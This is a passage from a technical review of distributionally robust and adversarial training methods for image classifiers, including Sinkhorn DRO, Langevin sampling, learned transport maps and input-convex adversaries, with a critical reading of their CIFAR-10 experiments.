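Suppose the exponential is 1 for half of the noisy copies of an image and 9 for the other half. The true average is 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. An estimate from one copy is either log 1 = 0 or log 9 = 2.20, so the average estimate is 1.10. With two copies the average estimate is 1.35, and with four it is 1.50. The estimates are too low on average because the logarithm is concave, and averaging them over many batches does not remove the error.

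The gradient has the same problem. It should be an average of the parameter gradients at the noisy copies, weighted in proportion to the exponentials. A single copy gets all the weight whatever its loss, so training on one sample per image is just training on random noise. Training is adversarial only with several copies of each image, because the weights then depend on the loss.

Using many copies reduces the bias but takes proportionally more computation. Wang and colleagues instead use multilevel sampling:

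1. Draw a level k between 0 and K at random, with each level half as likely as the one before.
2. Make 2ᵏ noisy copies of the image and compute the gradient from all of them together. If k is above 0, subtract the average of the two gradients that each half of the copies gives separately.
3. Divide the result by the probability of drawing level k.

Step 2 estimates how much the gradient changes when the number of copies doubles. These corrections, averaged over the random levels, add up to the gradient from 2ᴷ copies. With K = 10, the estimate has the same bias as one made from 1,024 copies but uses only 5.5 copies on average. Each extra level roughly halves the bias.

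Wang and colleagues prove that halving the final error takes about four times as many samples with this estimator, the same as for ERM, and eight times as many with the plain estimator. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the training set. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and that, as a function of the parameters, it is convex and has a bounded slope, which excludes deep networks.

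The constants can also be very large. With λ = 5 and η = 0.05, as in a later CIFAR-10 experiment, λη = 0.25, so a copy whose loss is 2.3 higher than another's gets e^(2.3/0.25), or about 9,900, times as much weight. A few rare copies can then determine the true gradient, and a small sample will usually miss them.

The image experiments in the Sinkhorn paper trained only a linear classifier, on features from a fixed ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the error of the classifier trained with Sinkhorn DRO rose more slowly with attack size than that of classifiers trained with ERM, Wasserstein DRO or DRO based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary in training altered the features, not the pixels, so these results provide little evidence about training a whole network.

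### Adjusting λ during training

A smooth objective also makes λ easier to choose for a given radius. Wang and colleagues search for λ by repeatedly narrowing an interval, but every trial value requires solving the training problem again, which for a deep network would mean several complete training runs. In their image experiments, they instead solved the problem with λ fixed and chose its value by cross-validation.

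In *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) use a closely related smoothing and update λ and the decision together. Their update of λ matches the one in the soft-limit method of Bui and colleagues, except that it uses the average transport cost under the smoothed worst-case distribution instead of the cost of a gradient attack's movements. They also prove that the search for λ can stay within a bounded interval and that the sampled gradients have bounded variance.

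The guarantees of Villuendas and colleagues require convex losses and bounded sets of decisions and scenarios. They test on traffic assignment and a spanning-tree problem, but not on a neural network. Sampling uses a lot of memory even on these problems. For a graph with 50 vertices and 350 edges, ten samples for each of 100 training scenarios come to about 122 million numbers per iteration, so they work on small batches.

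### Simulating the worst-case distribution

Random noise around an image seldom points in a harmful direction when the image has thousands of values. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore let the loss gradient guide the noise. For a fixed λ, the worst-case distribution around an example x has a density proportional to exp((ℓ(θ; z, y) − λ‖z − x‖²)/(λη)). Their basic method draws from it approximately by Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient ascent with random motion:

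1. Make m copies of the training image.
2. Move each copy by z ← z + s(∇ℓ(θ; z, y) − 2λ(z − x)) + √(2ληs) · ξ, where s is the step size and ξ is fresh normal noise.
3. Repeat step 2 K times, then update the network with the average parameter gradient over the copies.

Without the noise, step 2 is the gradient ascent used in the 2017 penalty method. A second version also gives each copy a weight, which grows if the copy has a high penalised loss. When a copy's weight becomes very small, the algorithm moves it to the position of another copy, so it stops using computation on copies stuck at poor local maxima.

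Xu and Zhu trained a network with ERM on 200 points in two crescent shapes, then attacked it with and without noise. Plain gradient ascent barely moved the points. With noise, copies of the points crossed a region of low loss and reached the other side of the decision boundary, so the average penalised loss first fell and then rose well above its starting value. A one-step attack has the same weakness as plain ascent here, because it relies on the gradient at the original point.

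The convergence theorem replaces the requirement that λ exceed L/2 with a log-Sobolev inequality, under which the starting point's influence on the random motion decays exponentially fast, even if the density has several peaks. The loss gradients must also change smoothly. Under these conditions, halving the final gradient of the training objective takes about 64 times as much computation. The factor is about 16 for the 2017 method, but only when λ exceeds L/2.

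The log-Sobolev condition can hold even when the sampler's guaranteed convergence is extremely slow. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves that the condition holds for every loss with a bounded range B, but the guaranteed convergence rate shrinks by a factor of exp(4B/(λη)). With λη = 0.25 and a loss that never exceeds 2.3, that factor is about 10¹⁶. Some slowdown is expected, because sampling with a very small η would find the global maximum, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

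Wang also objects that Xu and Zhu's constant step size leaves an error in the gradient that never vanishes. This seems minor to me, because their theorem only requires a gradient below a chosen target, and enough inner steps bring the error below that target too.

### A full network on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Xu and Zhu fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained ResNet-18, the largest network in the experiments on sampling methods. They used λ = 5, η = 0.05, eight copies per image and 20 inner steps. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.01 in the maximum norm, and the number of passes, counted from their settings.

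| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.65% | 27.54% | 1 | 19 |
| 2017 penalty method | 93.73% | 34.93% | 21 | 195 |
| Sinkhorn, multilevel sampling | 85.88% | 69.81% | about 2.6 | 85 |
| Langevin dynamics | 87.91% | 73.82% | 168 | 711 |
| Langevin with reweighted copies | 88.90% | 74.82% | 168 | 1,022 |

The gains over the penalty method are large, but the noise may explain most of them. At these settings, 20 Langevin steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to every input value. This noise moves an image by about 9 in Euclidean distance, while a loss gradient of size 1 moves it by 0.09. Even along the gradient, the noise is typically larger than the attack. The three methods that add noise are much more robust than the other two in the table, but less accurate on unaltered images. The multilevel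 method achieves most of the improvement without ever computing an input gradient.

The comparison omits a network trained on the same noise without an adversary, which would settle the question. It also omits ordinary adversarial training. The penalty method used a λ of 5, where Bui and colleagues also found it weak. The largest attack in the experiment was 0.015 on an image scale of 0 to 1, less than half the usual 8/255.

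Langevin training took 37 times as long per epoch as ERM, and reweighting the copies raised this to 54 times. These ratios are well below the pass counts, partly because a graphics card can process the eight copies in parallel. Reweighting added 44% to the training time and raised robust accuracy by one percentage point. Theory doesn't guarantee even that gain, because the known speed-up depends on a starting condition that Xu and Zhu say they cannot verify for these problems.

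### One step per visit

Wang's single-loop algorithm avoids the long inner loop by storing an altered copy of every training image and moving that copy one Langevin step each time the image appears in a batch. With one copy per image, each update takes a single forward and backward pass, which provides the gradients for both the copy and the network, as in free adversarial training. But a copy needs 20 epochs to take 20 steps, and the network changes in the meantime.

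The convergence theorem assumes infinitely many copies per image. Its bound on the computation is proportional to the number of batches in an epoch and grows 64-fold when the target gradient halves. Storage also limits the method, since the copies would take about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 but roughly 770 for full-size ImageNet images. Random cropping, a standard part of image training, would complicate the method further because a stored copy matches only one version of its image.

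Wang tested the algorithm on convolutional networks with three layers. On MNIST, it consistently beat Wasserstein DRO, and more reference noise helped against larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, reference noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per input value improved robustness, but a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 10%, no better than guessing.

The noise level therefore needs careful tuning, in addition to λ, the step size and the numbers of steps and copies. The choice of λ seems to matter less. When Xu and Zhu varied λ 20-fold on MNIST, the robust accuracy of their reweighted method stayed between 89.1% and 91.4%, above the penalty method's best result of 87.1%.

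### Training a network to produce the attack

The methods above compute altered versions of particular images. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead train a transport map T, a function that turns any image into its altered version. The map maximises

average of [ ℓ(θ; T(x), y) − λ‖T(x) − x‖² ]

If the data come from a continuous distribution, Brenier's theorem implies that a map sending each image to a single place can represent the worst case. The map is a flow, a network that learns a velocity and moves each image along it gradually. Xu and colleagues build the flow from blocks and train them one after another by gradient descent. Each training step needs a gradient pass through the classifier and several evaluations of the flow, because the image moves in small increments. To train a robust classifier, the method alternates between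 updating the flow and updating the classifier.

Xu and colleagues argue that a worst case confined to the training points is slow to compute and useless for new data. The usual discrete formulation is a linear program whose unknowns grow with the square of the number of examples, so 5,000 images require about 25 million unknowns. However, the penalty methods avoid that program, and an image classifier can classify new images no matter how its training data were altered. The stronger argument is that a trained map can attack a new image without searching, while an iterative attack has to start again. The advantage over a one-step attack is small, because that attack needs only one gradient pass per new image.

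The theory in the 2023 paper describes the best map but does not establish how quickly training finds it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, prove convergence rates for a simpler scheme:

1. Move the stored altered copy of each image one step up the penalised loss.
2. Update the classifier by one step down the loss on the altered copies.
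3. Train a separate network to reproduce the movement from each original image to its altered copy.

The third step gives a map that can be applied to new images, and the classifier's gradients do not have to pass through it. Each iteration takes one or two gradient passes through the classifier, plus training the map network.

Cheng and colleagues prove that halving the final gradient takes about four times as many iterations. This factor cannot be compared with the factor of 64 for Langevin training, because the theorem uses exact averages over the whole data distribution, while the Langevin bounds are on the number of noisy gradients computed from samples. The theorem requires a smooth loss and one of several further conditions, such as a λ large enough to leave a single peak or a weaker condition under which every stationary point is a maximum. Another variant allows a smaller λ if the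 interaction between the classifier and the map is strong enough. With a small λ, the guarantee covers only a stationary point, which may be far from the worst case. The guarantee applies to the stored copies, not to the network that imitates them.

Both groups tested their maps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues trained neural classifiers on these datasets and report that the learned map generalized to test images.

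The newest of these adversaries is a complete generative model. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) starts from a generator that predicts outcomes, such as pedestrians' paths, and trains a second generator to produce similar but harmful ones. It measures similarity by a Sinkhorn divergence between two batches of samples. For each decision update, the algorithm repeatedly trains the adversarial generator for a few steps, then raises the penalty λ if the divergence exceeds the radius and lowers it otherwise. This enforces a chosen radius without a separate search for λ, but requires many generator updates for every decision update.

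Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for decisions with a convex loss, but say the algorithm generally finds an approximate stationary point rather than a certified maximum. Their robust decisions reduced regret by 60% in an inventory problem with rare conditions and halved collisions in a navigation task. These experiments optimise a decision against a generator and do not train an image classifier or a linear layer on fixed features.

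## The 2026 case that attacking each example separately wastes the budget

Most of the attacks described so far search for each example's altered version separately, even when the examples share a budget. In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argued that this makes the adversary weaker. When the loss has several peaks, separate searches can move two examples to positions that would take less total movement to reach if the examples swapped destinations. Part of the budget is then used on movement that doesn't increase the loss. The paper proposes two methods to avoid this waste. On CIFAR-10, both produced more robust models than pointwise training, at five to six times the training time, but it is doubtful that reducing waste is what made the models more robust.

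### Two examples that could swap targets

Suppose the adversary moves one example from 0 to 3 and another from 1 to 2. The squared movements are 9 and 1, for a total of 10. If the examples swap targets, the squared movements are 4 and 4, for a total of 8, and the altered dataset still consists of the points 2 and 3.

A map from original to altered positions is cyclically monotone if no exchange of targets, within a pair or any larger group, lowers the total squared movement. On a line, this means that the examples keep their order. In higher dimensions, a pair x₁ and x₂ with targets z₁ and z₂ passes the test if

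(z₁ − z₂) · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0

If the product is negative, swapping the targets saves twice its size in squared movement.

With a fixed λ, the best adversary leaves no such swap available, because any such swap would improve its objective. The altered points stay the same, so the average loss doesn't change, while the penalty falls.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the adversary's error, meaning how far its penalised loss falls short of the maximum. Let Q be the altered dataset. The waste is the mean squared movement minus W₂(P, Q)², the least that any plan needs to produce Q. (The paper calls this the Monge gap.) Switching to the cheapest plan would save λ times the waste without changing the loss, so

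adversary's error ≥ λ × waste

Zero waste is necessary for the best adversary but far from sufficient. An adversary that leaves every example unchanged also has zero waste, and training against it is the same as ERM.

### Two points that climb the wrong peaks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loss that has two peaks, one of height 200 at (6, 2) and one of height 500 at (−6, −2). Each peak is eight times as wide horizontally as vertically. The examples start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and λ is 3.

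The first example starts to the left of the second, nearer the high peak horizontally, but its vertical coordinate of 1 puts it on the slope of the low peak. Separate gradient ascent moves it right, to (2.17, 1.98), and moves the second example left, to (−3.96, −2.00), so they swap left-right order. The squared distances they move add up to 36.6. Swapping their endpoints would reduce the total to 28.0.

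The loss is about 159 at the first target and 469 at the second, which allows a comparison of the adversary's options:

| Choice of targets | Average penalised loss |
|---|---|
| Separate ascent | 259 |
| Swapped targets | 272 |
| Both examples at the second target | 403 |
| Both examples at their own best points | 405 |

Separate ascent falls short of the maximum by about 147, and wasted budget accounts for only 13 of that. Most of the shortfall arises because the first example climbed the low peak. A swap can't correct this, because it always leaves one example on that peak.

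The paper also constructs a training problem in which attacking each example separately stops learning completely. The training objective is the loss minus a constant, multiplied by a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. The constant is chosen so that the gradient for θ is zero at the points found by separate ascent, which leaves θ at its starting value of 1. When both examples are moved up the high peak, the gradient is positive and θ can fall. Because the constant was chosen to produce the failure, the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

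### Examples with different labels

The argument for swapping assumes that the loss depends only on position. In classification, it also depends on the label, which the adversary can't change. After a swap between a cat and a dog, the network has to classify each altered picture under the other label, and the total loss can fall.

Suppose one example is at z = −0.1 with loss z and another, of a different class, is at z = 0.1 with loss −z. With λ = 1, the best adversary moves each by 0.5, to 0.4 and −0.4. Swapping these endpoints would reduce the total squared movement from 0.50 to 0.18, but it would also reduce the total loss from 0.8 to −0.8. The best adversary therefore violates cyclical monotonicity. The two examples lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and attacks usually succeed near such boundaries.

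The theorem still holds among examples with the same label. But the CIFAR-10 experiments keep labels fixed, so requiring an adversary to satisfy the condition across all the images at once imposes a restriction that the true worst case need not meet.

### Letting examples share their solutions

The first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, lets the examples in a batch adopt each other's positions:

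1. Put the unaltered examples of the batch into a pool of candidate positions.
2. For each example, compute the penalised loss at every position in the pool, measuring distance from that example's own original. Move the example to the best position.
3. Run K steps of gradient ascent on every example. The new positions replace the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, then do step 2 once more.
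5. Update the network on the final positions.

The method can move several examples to the same position, so it isn't limited to swapping positions between examples. In the two-peak case, it immediately moves the first example to the second one's starting point, because the loss there is higher by more than the penalty for the move, and both examples then climb the higher peak.

Step 2 compares every example with every position, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size. For 256 CIFAR-10 images, this means about 65,000 distances, which take about 200 million multiplications. That is still little computation compared with a gradient pass for the batch.

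With enough examples, the method provably gets close to the best adversary for any λ above zero, whereas separate ascent has such a guarantee only when λ exceeds L/2. The proof works because, in a large enough batch, almost every example's best position has another example close by. The proof also assumes a loss with a bounded slope and a finite L, and data that can occur anywhere in the input space.

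This guarantee is irrelevant to images because it requires batches far larger than the 256 examples used in the experiments. Even for normally distributed data, the paper's bound on the batch size grows like (1/ε)^(m/2), where ε is the permitted error and m is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so halving ε multiplies the required batch size by 2^1,536, a number with 463 digits.

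Sharing can do harm in a small batch, because an example may jump to a position that looks better at first but leads to a lower peak than its own starting point would have. Running the ascent before the first exchange would prevent this but would lose the guarantee for large batches. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried both orders and found that exchanging first consistently gave the smaller error.

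### An adversary that cannot waste movement

The second remedy trains a network to produce the altered data, as Xu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues do with their transport maps, but it allows only cyclically monotone maps, which waste none of the budget. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has a kink). On a line, for example, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the map never reverses the order of two points.

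The adversary is therefore an input-convex neural network, which computes a single number ψ(x) that is convex in the input x. Three design rules keep it convex:

- The weights from one hidden layer to the next are never negative.
- The activation functions are convex and never decrease.
- Direct connections from the input may have weights of either sign, because adding a linear function does not affect convexity.

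The last layer also adds a convex quadratic function of the input, and the rank of this function limits how many independent directions it can use. The altered image is the gradient of ψ at x. If ψ is half the squared length of x, its gradient is x itself, which leaves the image unchanged. Training starts near this map.

For each batch, the algorithm takes K gradient steps on the adversary's weights to raise the average penalised loss. It then alters the images with the resulting map and updates the classifier. The adversary keeps its weights from one batch to the next and can alter images it was not trained on.

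The design guarantees zero waste for every setting of the weights. It does not guarantee that training finds a strong adversary.

### Accuracy and training time on CIFAR-10

The main comparison adds five methods to the earlier CIFAR-10 test of the penalty method (separate ascent). As before, λ was 30, each ResNet-18 had 50 epochs of robust training after ERM, and AutoAttack used a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Multi-start ascent took three rounds of 10 inner steps per batch, while separate ascent and pointwise PGD took 20 steps. The convex network had four hidden layers of 64 units and took 20 steps on its weights.

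| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Seconds | Multiple of pointwise time | Estimated waste (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise PGD | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 | 1.0 | 8.06 |
| Separate ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 | 2.0 | 8.01 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 | 5.5 | 4.71 |
| Convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 | 6.1 | 0.001 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 49.61% | 6,241 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
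| Langevin with reweighted copies | 91.03% | 50.37% | 6,396 | 9.7 | 56.3 |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 11,051 | 16.8 | 32.5 |

Under AutoAttack, the convex network was 7.45 percentage points more accurate than pointwise training, and multi-start ascent was 4.21 points more accurate. Both were also more accurate on unaltered images. The convex network's accuracy was only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, this is good evidence that the network's robustness is not merely due to gradient masking.

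The paper's table contradicts its claims that the convex network trains faster than every other DRO baseline and that only pointwise training is faster. Separate ascent, one of the DRO baselines, took a third as long as the convex network, and multi-start ascent was also slightly faster.

The appendix describes these times as seconds per epoch on four A100 GPUs, while the main text treats them as total training times. The multiples are the same either way, but if the appendix is right, 50 epochs took about 9 hours for pointwise training and 56 hours for the convex network.

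The slowest rows do not represent the methods they are named after well, because the researchers implemented those methods differently. For Sinkhorn DRO, they replaced the multilevel sampling of Wang and colleagues, whose estimates were too noisy on images, with 20 Langevin steps on eight copies of each image. They trained the unconstrained network directly on the penalised loss, whereas Cheng and colleagues train theirs to imitate copies that gradient ascent has already moved.

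Results on other kinds of shift were mixed. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the test images, multi-start ascent averaged 83.23% and the convex network 82.77%, compared with 81.92% for ERM and 79.89% for pointwise training. On CIFAR-10.1 and a similar test set, CIFAR-10.2, the convex network beat the other robust methods but scored 4.6 and 3.0 points below ERM.

### Does less waste explain the gains?

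Removing all the measured waste from separate ascent would raise the adversary's average penalised loss by only λ times the waste, or 30 × 0.0008 = 0.024. Multi-start ascent reduces this figure to 0.014. A difference of 0.01 in cross-entropy seems far too small to produce a 5.6-point gain in accuracy.

Even these figures may be too high, because the paper's estimate is an upper bound on the true waste. Multi-start ascent ends with an exchange that should remove all waste within a batch, at least among images of the same class, yet its estimated waste is more than half that of separate ascent. Some of each estimate may therefore be measurement error, or waste that only an exchange between batches could remove.

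The robustness ranking does not follow the waste either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that the two most robust methods waste least, but Langevin training with reweighted copies wasted seven times as much as separate ascent and was more robust. In another experiment, with a linear classifier trained on fixed image features, the unconstrained network had the second-highest waste of the six DRO methods and was nearly as robust as the convex network. They acknowledge that the waste does not determine the ranking, since it only sets a lower limit on the error.

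The clearest evidence comes from their tests of different convex networks, all of which have zero waste by design. With the same four hidden layers, accuracy under PGD rose from 47.56% to 58.11% as the rank of the quadratic part rose from 16 to 512. Separate ascent reached 52.41% and pointwise training 53.37%. A convex network with too little capacity is therefore worse than either, despite wasting nothing. (The paper concludes that rank matters more than the size of the hidden layers, although its largest network reached 57.28% with a rank of only 8.)

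It is also unclear whether the convex network is the stronger adversary on a given classifier. In the paper's parameter counts, each additional unit of rank adds 3,072 weights, one per colour value, so the network apparently receives the image but not its label. In the two cases the paper measured, with ranks of 1 and 2, the hidden layers contributed less than a tenth as much as the quadratic part, whose gradient applies the same linear transformation to every image. A map dominated by one linear transformation cannot closely match each image's own loss gradient.

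The learned perturbations transfer fairly well between networks. When the researchers applied perturbations learned against one ResNet-18 to four others, 82% to 91% of the source network's errors carried over, and 73% to 81% carried over to vision transformers, a different architecture. Training on such general perturbations may help for reasons other than finding the exact worst case. Comparing the penalised loss that each adversary reaches on the same frozen classifier would directly test how well each finds the worst case, but the paper doesn't report those values.

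Multi-start ascent raises a different puzzle, because a CIFAR-10 image should almost never move to another image's position. If two images differ by a typical 0.1 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, their squared distance is about 31. With λ = 30, moving one to the other's position adds a penalty of over 900, which is more than any realistic rise in cross-entropy could offset.

Other differences between the two kinds of ascent could explain the gain. Multi-start ascent took 30 steps instead of 20 and used constant step sizes of 0.1 and then 0.05, while separate ascent adapted its steps. Both constants exceed the convergence theorems' limit of 0.033 at λ = 30. If applied directly, a step of 0.1 would reverse each image's movement and multiply it by five, so the code presumably scales the steps, perhaps by averaging over the batch. A run with the same steps but no exchanges would show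 how much the sharing contributes.

Sharing between examples can help when they are close together. In a least-squares problem with a single uncertain number, separate ascent provably wastes none of the budget. Multi-start ascent still did better, because examples stuck at low peaks could be moved to higher ones.

The method also did well at balancing a pole on a cart, where the adversary changes only the pole's mass and length. The theory fits this task better because there are no labels. With λ = 1 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, agents lasted an average of 342 steps when trained with separate ascent, 570 with multi-start ascent, and 829 when trained against the convex network.

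But Sinkhorn DRO and the unconstrained network wasted only about a tenth as much of the budget as separate ascent on this task, and their agents lasted 246 and 228 steps. The agent trained without an adversary lasted 186 steps even under the original physics, so part of the improvement may come from better training in general.

### A weak baseline

The pointwise network in the 2026 comparison is much less robust than older ones. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and tested published networks with it. One was a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the ResNet-18, from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). It classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 67.68% under AutoAttack at the same Euclidean radius of 0.5. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 17 points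 above the 2026 pointwise baseline and 10 points above the convex network.

Stopping training at a bad moment is unlikely to explain the difference. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* found that robust error often rises late in training, but in one set of runs at this radius it rose only from 29.2% to 31.6%. The difference may instead come from the 2026 recipe, which starts from an ERM network and adds 50 epochs of robust training, or from the attack's adaptive step sizes.

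Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they did not aim for a state-of-the-art training pipeline. The shared recipe makes their comparison fairer, but a method that adds seven points to a weak baseline may add much less to a strong one. The CIFAR-10 table has no error bars, and there appears to be no published reply or replication as of early December 2026.

More computation brought only modest further gains. Raising the convex network's inner steps from 20 to 50 increased its accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.71% to 58.81%. Lowering λ from 60 to 30 in stages, with 20 steps, gave 58.92%. The paper does not test what pointwise training could achieve with six times its computation, for instance with a larger network.

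### Why short steps leave nothing to swap

The argument is weak for one-step methods at small δ. Asadulaev, Shutov and colleagues (2022) proved in *Connecting adversarial attacks and optimal transport for domain adaptation* that an attack is cyclically monotone if no example moves further than half the smallest distance between any two examples. They needed this for domain adaptation, where they altered images from a new source so that an existing classifier would recognise them, then matched each image to its altered copy.

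The proof uses the triangle inequality once. If every two examples are at least 2r apart and none moves further than r, each example is within r of its own target and at least r from every other target. Exchanging targets therefore cannot reduce the total movement. The result holds for any attack, loss and labels.

For pointwise attacks with a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the condition is that any two images are at least 1 apart, which is a typical difference of only 0.018 per colour value, or less than five levels out of 255. Apart from near-duplicates, CIFAR-10 images should easily meet this condition. Pointwise training in the 2026 comparison therefore probably wasted none of its budget, although its estimated waste was slightly higher than that of separate ascent.

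For a smooth loss, a one-step attack can avoid waste even when examples are close together. With a fixed λ, it moves x to x + ∇ₓℓ/(2λ), which is the gradient of

½‖x‖² + ℓ(θ; x, y)/(2λ)

This function is convex in x if λ is at least L/2, the threshold from the 2017 penalty method. The one-step attack on examples with the same label is then already the gradient of a convex function, a property that the 2026 method needs a second network to enforce. With a fixed radius, the corresponding condition is δ ≤ Υ/L.

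A shared budget can still move some images far. In the earlier example where only 1% of the images have a sizeable gradient, those images move ten times as far as δ. At δ = 0.5 they move a distance of 5, so the condition requires images to be at least 10 apart, and some pairs may be closer than that. At δ = 0.05 they move only 0.5, and the condition again holds for almost any two photographs.
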